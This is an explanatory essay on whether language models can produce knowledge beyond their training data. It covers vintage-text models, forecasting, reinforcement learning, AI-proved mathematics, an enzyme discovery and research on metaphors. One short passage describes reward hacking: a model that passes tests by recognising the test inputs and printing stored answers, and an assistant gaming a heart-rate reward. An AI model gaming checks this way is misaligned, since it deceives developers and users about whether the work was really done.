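TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero on later events does not show that its training data was free of later text, because it recalled almost nothing from before its cutoff either. Even talkie recalled only about a third of the earlier events under the strict standard, so its training data could easily have covered a later event that it failed to mention in this test. Its developers know of leaks from after the cutoff. An earlier version with 7 billion weights named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936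 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can recall some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Most leaks come from wrong dates. A library may catalog a journal under the year it began, so a volume published decades later passes the filter. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes misdated in this way. Editors also add new introductions and footnotes to old books.

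Training a vintage model to hold a conversation exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. The 7-billion-weight version spoke in listicles after this training. In a blog post with the same title as the team's report, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the chat model isn't as pure as the base model for this reason.

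Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, accepting an answer for training only if every word in it came from a passage written before 1914 or from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". An answer based on a passage about kites couldn't mention an airliner unless the passage did. Claude Opus, a modern AI, still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed them. The resulting model won 46.5 percent of comparisons with GPT-1900, which was trained on freely written modern answers, so the restriction seems to have made the model only slightly worse.

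### Programming without having seen a computer

The programming language Python dates from 1991, so no document from 1930 contains a program written in it. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked vintage models to write new ones. A model passed a problem if at least one of 100 attempts worked. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts would pass about 63 percent of the time.

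The vintage models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. For the most interesting one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

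Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that makes small random edits to an example will also produce the minus sign sometimes, and talkie had 100 attempts. An inverse that needed two or three coordinated changes would be harder to produce by luck. Still, talkie wrote a working program in a language that didn't exist when its training texts were written, and the examples in the prompt didn't contain the answer.

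### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said in February 2026 that one could train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He thinks a system that did this would have artificial general intelligence.

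The choice of year matters a lot. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, which makes the speed of light an upper limit. He had also published the idea that a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration, and Hermann Minkowski had described space and time as a single geometry. A model trained up to 1911 would start with all of these ideas, which a model trained up to 1900 would lack.

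Judges would also need a way to tell a real theory from vague talk about curved space. General relativity predicts that the closest point of a planet's orbit to the sun moves forward slightly on each trip, by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which adds up to 43 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), the part of its motion that Newton's law had left unexplained.

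A model could give the right number for Mercury without working it out, because it could have read the formula that the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber published in 1898. That formula gives the same result as general relativity, although physicists later rejected Gerber's derivation. The bending of starlight by the sun is a better check. General relativity gives 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, but Einstein's 1911 paper gave about half that, so a model that only repeated the literature of 1911 would get this wrong.

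Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he accepts that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but argues that they can't invent new explanatory hypotheses. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he reasons that models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory had almost no errors left to reduce. He thinks a model would have blamed Mercury's deviation from its predicted orbit on an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did.

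Besides making some wrong predictions, Newton's theory of gravity conflicts with special relativity, because it has gravity act instantly at any distance and special relativity sets a speed limit. Both theories were in print by 1905, so a model could identify the conflict without any new measurement. That wouldn't be enough to produce Einstein's solution, and several physicists of the time tried others.

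Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. What a success would mean therefore depends largely on the wording of the prompt. A prompt that asks how gravity can be reconciled with special relativity supplies the problem. One that mentions a falling elevator also supplies the key idea, leaving mostly mathematics. Even encouraging good answers and correcting bad ones can lead a model to the theory step by step. Experimenters could guard against this by fixing their prompts in advance and publishing every attempt.

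Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question but don't report trying to answer it. A failure by today's vintage models would mean little, because they do too poorly on school science to be plausible candidates for discovering general relativity, whatever their training data contained. On a set of difficult school science questions, Luo and colleagues found that talkie's base version got 35.6 percent right, TypewriterLM 27.9 and GPT-1900 23.9. Guessing among the four options would get 25 percent.

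Some of the weakness comes from how researchers ask. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. Conversational training matters even more for recall. Talkie strictly recalled 34.5 percent of earlier events with it and 2.9 percent without it. A physics prompt in modern English could fail to show much of what a model can do if the model hasn't been trained to answer questions.

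The modern twin is a useful control because it is the same size as talkie and has had the chance to read about general relativity. If the twin can't follow an argument in the theory, talkie's failure to invent the theory probably reflects the models' size and doesn't support the claim that models can't go beyond past data. Researchers could also ask talkie to derive results that were well known by 1930. Failing at those would show that talkie lacks basic ability in physics.

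Larger vintage models would make the test fairer. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. The Hugging Face page for talkie lists three models, all with 13 billion weights. Old text is limited, though, and the K2 models were trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens. Much of the surviving English text comes from the 19th century or later, so the model of 1633 that Felin and Holweg imagined would have far less training text. If a model trained on everything printed before 1911 fails, it might still have succeeded with as much text as current models get.

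### Forecasting with and without the news

Forecasting avoids many of these difficulties because researchers can use the newest models and outcomes can't leak before they happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

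Forecasts from the weights alone test what a model has learned about how the world usually develops. Talkie's forecasts are entertaining but hard to score. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its output calls a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but adds that a spark could set Europe alight. In Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, another user gets predictions that a world war will come in 1936 and that the sun will have stopped shining by 1999. Picking the best answer afterwards would make talkie seem able to foresee the war. A fair test would ask the same question many times and count how often talkie predicts war. The question would also have to state the date, since talkie's developers say the model can't work out its own cutoff.

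Most AI forecasting systems read news articles before making a forecast. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without a news search on 914 questions from forecasting websites. GPT-4 without search had a Brier score of 0.208 (lower is better). Their full system, which searched for articles, used a specially trained model and averaged several forecasts, scored 0.179. The combined forecast of the websites' human users scored 0.149. Because the full system had other improvements besides search, the difference between the first two scores doesn't measure the effect of news alone.

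Testing models on questions whose answers are already known gives faster results, but answers can leak again. A search engine may find an article edited after the event. Daniel Paleka and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a researcher in 2026 uses only settled questions, and one asks whether a certain minister will resign before 2030. That question can be settled by then only if the minister has resigned or died in office, so a model that understands how the researcher chose it can guess that the minister resigned without knowing any politics.

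Live contests are more trustworthy, and AI systems have improved quickly in them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal cups in which people and AI systems predict the same events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 cup. In 2026 an AI system won a cup for the first time.

One win doesn't show that AI systems now forecast better than the best people. A cup has only a few dozen questions, many on related subjects, and finishing first among hundreds of entrants usually takes some luck as well as skill. The Forecasting Research Institute compares human and AI predictions over many more questions, and in October 2025 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was still ahead. The group scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better, after an adjustment for the different questions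 they had answered.

A win with fresh news is also different evidence from a good forecast by talkie. A system that reads current news, as its human rivals do, has information that its weights lack, so its success can't show how well it could forecast from its weights alone. It does show that a model can draw useful conclusions about events that nobody has yet recorded. How much of the success is due to the model depends on what it found, since it can do well by copying betting odds or other people's forecasts. Organizers could measure this by running the same model without search, with news only, and with both news and odds.

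## Learning by trial and checking: results that no person had written down

A forecasting system that searches the news gets new information from what people have written, but a system can also get it by trying something and seeing what happens, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this will become the main way AI systems learn. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* summarizes their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, as a forecast that AI systems will depend less and less on data from people.

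Silver and Sutton accept much of the argument that imitation ties a model to the past. They write that a system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one view to the next by making predictions and testing them. Silver and Sutton conclude that AI systems should do the same, but Felin and Sako think such steps can't be automated.

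According to *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), the proposal for such an era builds on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by making attempts and having a program check them.

### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained a network to predict experts' moves, using about 30 million positions from human games. They then had it play against versions of itself and made the moves from won games more likely. The 37th move of the second game, played by AlphaGo, astonished the commentators. The program estimated that a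 human player would choose it about once in 10,000 times.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and started from the rules alone. Given a board position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The system played games against itself in this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game, which made the next round of search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. During training, it rediscovered opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, and it later dropped some of them in favor of its own. AlphaZero used the same method for chess and the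 Japanese game shogi.

The parrot and library metaphors fit this history poorly, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy or catalog. But Go is unusually well suited to learning by trial and checking, because its rules cover every possible position and determine the correct winner with very little computation.

Even so, learning from self-play can leave gaps. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a top Go program that had also learned by playing itself. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. KataGo had played millions of games, but only against versions of itself, and none of them had tried this tactic.

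### How checked attempts change a language model

Developers train language models in a similar way, except that the models start from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The training program gives the model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
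2. The model writes several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

A widely used version of step 4 compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

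advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage determines how strongly the training pushes toward an attempt or away from it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2 percent of its attempts. The probability of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73.

If exactly one of the 64 attempts succeeds, the average reward is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13, so training strongly reinforces the one solution that worked. Once the success rate reaches 10 percent, a set of 64 attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one success and averages about six, which speeds up learning.

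If all 64 attempts fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in a million, that happens more than 99.99 percent of the time. The method therefore depends on pretraining to make the success rate high enough that some attempts succeed by chance.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, developers supply the problem and a way of checking the answer, and the model supplies the steps, so nobody has to write out a solution. But a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average when 98 percent of the verdicts are no, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from nearly every token. This is a reason to suspect that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has.

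### Whether the training adds ability

Yue and colleagues tested this suspicion with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A high pass@256 means that the model can find a solution to most of the problems, though perhaps very rarely. To estimate it reliably, researchers take n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one:

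pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of ten attempts is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50 percent.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on 2,000 competition-style problems. The table gives its percentage scores on 821 similar problems it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
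|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The training nearly tripled the model's accuracy, but it reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several other models and in programming. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

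Lucky guesses could distort the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and for five of six such AIME problems. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where an attempt has to pass every test.

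They also contrast their results with AlphaGo Zero's. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, so a program can start by playing at random and still finish games. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and random text practically never solves a problem. Pretraining makes the model's attempts plausible enough to sometimes succeed, but it also keeps the model close to methods it already knows.

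Several replies appeared within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged the reasoning correct as well as the answer, and by that measure the trained models stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt, and it generally improved most where the base model had been weakest.

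Lifan Yuan and colleagues controlled more carefully for what the model knew beforehand. They invented functions that change strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught them to a model one at a time. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of the functions also improved the model's results on longer combinations, which it had never practiced. Training on written solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

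Both sides may be partly right, because a base model can sometimes get each step of a proof right and still almost never complete the whole proof. Suppose a proof takes three steps and the base model gets each one right 2 percent of the time. It will find the whole proof about eight times in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50 percent, the model will find the proof one time in eight.

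So Yue and colleagues' results describe the fairly short training runs of early 2025 and don't set a limit on the method. They say that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) examines that possibility for training that adjusts the difficulty of the problems as the model learns. The dispute matters less to a user, who usually asks once and can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that user, a model that has gone from 10 to 28 percent has learned something useful.

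### Training on unchecked output

In reinforcement learning, models learn from text that they wrote themselves. Training on such text can also ruin a model, a problem researchers call model collapse. In the 2024 experiment that Felin and Holweg cite, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were different colors.

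It happens partly because rare things drop out of a sample. Suppose each document a model writes has a 1 percent chance of mentioning church towers. If it writes 100 documents, the chance that none mentions them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about church towers. Each generation of models also picks up the previous generation's mistakes and adds its own.

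A checker can make a model's own output useful for training because it adds information that the model didn't have. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its sums right. Training it on all of them would mean that 40 percent of the examples were wrong. If a calculator removes the wrong sums first, all the remaining examples are correct. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that selecting generated examples this way, even with a checker that makes some mistakes, can prevent model collapse, the decline in quality that can come from training on generated data.

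The harder the problems, the more accurate a checker has to be, so one that works well for homework can be nearly useless for research. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, then out of 100 attempts the checker accepts 60 correct answers and four wrong ones, so 94 percent of the answers it accepts are correct. If the model is right only 2 percent of the time, the checker accepts two correct answers and about ten wrong ones, so only 17 percent are correct.

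Even a perfect checker doesn't restore solutions that a model has stopped producing. The falling pass@256 scores in the table reflect a milder form of the loss seen in model collapse, because training favored the solutions that succeeded most often and rarer ones disappeared.

### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Programs that verify formal proofs are nearly perfect checkers, and the largest claims of AI discovery in 2026 are about mathematics. Many of these claims involve problems from the many hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists the problems on his website.

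A claim from October 2025 shows why it matters who checks a result. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

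The research institute Epoch AI tried to rule out such mistakes with a test called FrontierMath Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in the formal language Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model has no internet access but can use mathematical software and copies of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. Nobody knew a proof of any of the 68 in August 2026, so a model whose training data end before then can't have memorized one.

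Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem, $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
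|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof means no such fraction exists.

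This is good evidence of discovery, because people supplied the problems, the formal statements and the older literature, but no hints about the proofs. However, the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, and most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five tries each. Epoch AI points out that requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. For an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

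By 29 October the number of solved problems had risen to 17. Many of the solutions came from a collection of proofs that OpenAI published that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000, and note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results.

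Without the other prompts, outsiders can't tell how much help the model had. The model's success rate is also uncertain. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 percent, but the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI found too minor to publish. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

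About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. The rest depend on readers to check them, and readers soon found problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a wrong sign had invalidated one argument and two papers relied on it. The company also revised 14 others. Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because experts had had only one day and had not read everything. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

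Even a Lean proof needs further checking. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the result stands, but mathematicians who study the paper aren't studying the proof that the computer checked.

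The most careful outside check so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, which is half of another famous problem. Five outside physicists compared the statement in the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

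Mathematicians can thus have excellent reason to accept a theorem whose proof nobody has followed. The October collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are intractable to approximate even slightly better than current methods do. The proof has a Lean certificate, but almost no human had understood it when Aaronson (2026) wrote about it a day later in *The Mathocalypse*. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told him that the paper read as if someone on psychedelics had written it.

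Much of what the model used came from people. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that its solution is far off. Scientific American found that two recent papers by mathematicians had laid the groundwork for a group theory result that OpenAI announced in August, though the company's press release didn't mention them.

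The dispute about Navier–Stokes is more serious. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The Lean code can't settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

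More results followed in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that three separately written programs accepted Anthropic's proof, but that there was no record yet of a full review by mathematicians. These theorems are strong evidence against the claim that a model can only repeat or average what people have written, because a model can prove something new even if all its techniques come from the literature.

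### An enzyme system in virus DNA

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and narrowed them down to 20.

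One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Humans did all the laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's first experiments suggest the system may be programmable, like CRISPR, but its function is still unknown.

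Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They hadn't published their results, but they had shared key findings with Claude, which they had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says he worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work, and adds that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims to have discovered the repeats beside it, but Mestre says his group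 had found them more than a year before.

If both accounts are accurate, Claude found the pattern in the DNA without Mestre's help but wasn't the first to find it. This would be good evidence that a model can learn from raw measurements, but no evidence that it can find what people can't. If Mestre's notes reached the training data, the agents may have recognized the pattern because they had in effect read about it. Anthropic could make this explanation much less likely by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats.

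Anyone with the database can confirm that the repeats are there, but finding out what they do will take experiments. Outside scientists had not reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced the result.

### Questions without a cheap checker

Most questions are more like the enzyme than a Lean proof. OpenAI researchers who trained a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that the tasks they expect more general AI to do won't be easy to judge as correct or incorrect. No program can confirm that a history of the French Revolution is fair or that a city should build a tram.

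Some checks are too slow to train on. If one proposed drug in 50 works and each trial takes two years, a company can't run 64 trials for each of 2,000 diseases. Silver and Sutton suggest rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. These arrive faster, but they only stand in for what people want. A fitness assistant rewarded for a user's low resting heart rate could do well by recommending beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart.

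Models that learn from checks are good at finding gaps in those checks. Suppose a developer tests a model's sorting program on three lists. The model can pass by writing a program that recognizes those lists and prints stored answers, and training will then make it more likely to write programs of that kind. The developer can add more tests, but somebody has to think of them.

Developers can also use another language model as the judge, which is inexpensive and works on any subject, but its verdicts may be unreliable on difficult questions. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results and got a reply that the result was a serious hallucination and that nobody should cite it without a complete expert audit. She still didn't know whether the manuscript or the reply was wrong, because only an expert could determine that.

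People also still choose most of the problems. Bloom picked the 68 problems for Epoch AI, and Anthropic's biologists decided that reverse transcriptases were worth searching for. Felin and Holweg regard this part of discovery as the higher form of intelligence. OpenAI's collection may already contain exceptions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in it were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at the company, had come up with them. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked.

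## What the metaphors do to users, researchers and courts

Two people can read the same 722 manuscripts and disagree about whether the model that wrote them is more like an oracle or a parrot. That disagreement matters more if it affects what people do, such as whether users check an answer, which experiments researchers run or how judges rule on a lawsuit. The best-known evidence that a metaphor can have such effects comes from research on metaphors for crime.

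### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison and asked what the city should do. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others mainly suggested social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 percent named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, while the vast majority pointed to the statistics.

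Four more experiments tested how this works. A single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce the effect. Thinking of a synonym for one of those words before reading a report without the metaphor had no effect, so exposure to the word alone didn't explain the result. The metaphor influenced which of the city's problems people chose to investigate if it came in the first sentence of the report, but not if it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read after it.

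Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that these experiments had no neutral version for comparison, and that the rest of the crime report contained phrases that suit both a beast and a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened". They added a version that simply called crime a problem, and removed the suggestive phrases from half the reports. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the wording. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026 participants.

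Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Much of the paper concerns one policy option, a neighborhood watch program. People rated it as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011, but a 2014 sample rated it as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, the original effect reappeared in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, at about five percentage points. Reclassifying an answer in published data makes it possible to pick whichever classification produces the effect, although the new ratings do support this choice. Their new experiment is more convincing. It left out the neighborhood watch, and 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education.

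The table shows the percentage of people who favored enforcement in each experiment. Steen and colleagues' figures are for first choices, with the neighborhood watch counted as enforcement.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor repeated in the report | 74 | 56 |
| 2011, one word in the first sentence | 71 | 54 |
| 2011, synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 64 | 65 |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate, metaphor first | 40 | 22 |
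| 2011, choosing what to investigate, metaphor last | 31 | 36 |
| 2014, Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 53 | 55 |
| 2015, patrols or education | 61 | 53 |

In the last experiment, the metaphor changed the answer of roughly one person in 13. Political party made a much bigger difference, with 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor mattered more than party.

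A German replication with 115 participants had mixed results. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the effect when they excluded answers that mixed both approaches and used a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. The effect wasn't statistically significant under the original procedure. It is probably real but small, and it depends on the circumstances. In a 2024 review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, including Thibodeau, call such framing powerful but add that its effects "are not inevitable".

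### What people call AI, and whether they trust it

Writers on AI often cite the 2011 experiments. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) uses them to argue that metaphors have "enormous, often unnoticed, power over thought and action". It adds that calling AI a calculator, an oracle or an assistant shapes whether people trust it too much or use it too little. The later experiments support the claim that this power is often unnoticed better than the claim that it is enormous. Readers of the Addison report also knew nothing else about the city, whereas someone using a chatbot can see how well it performs.

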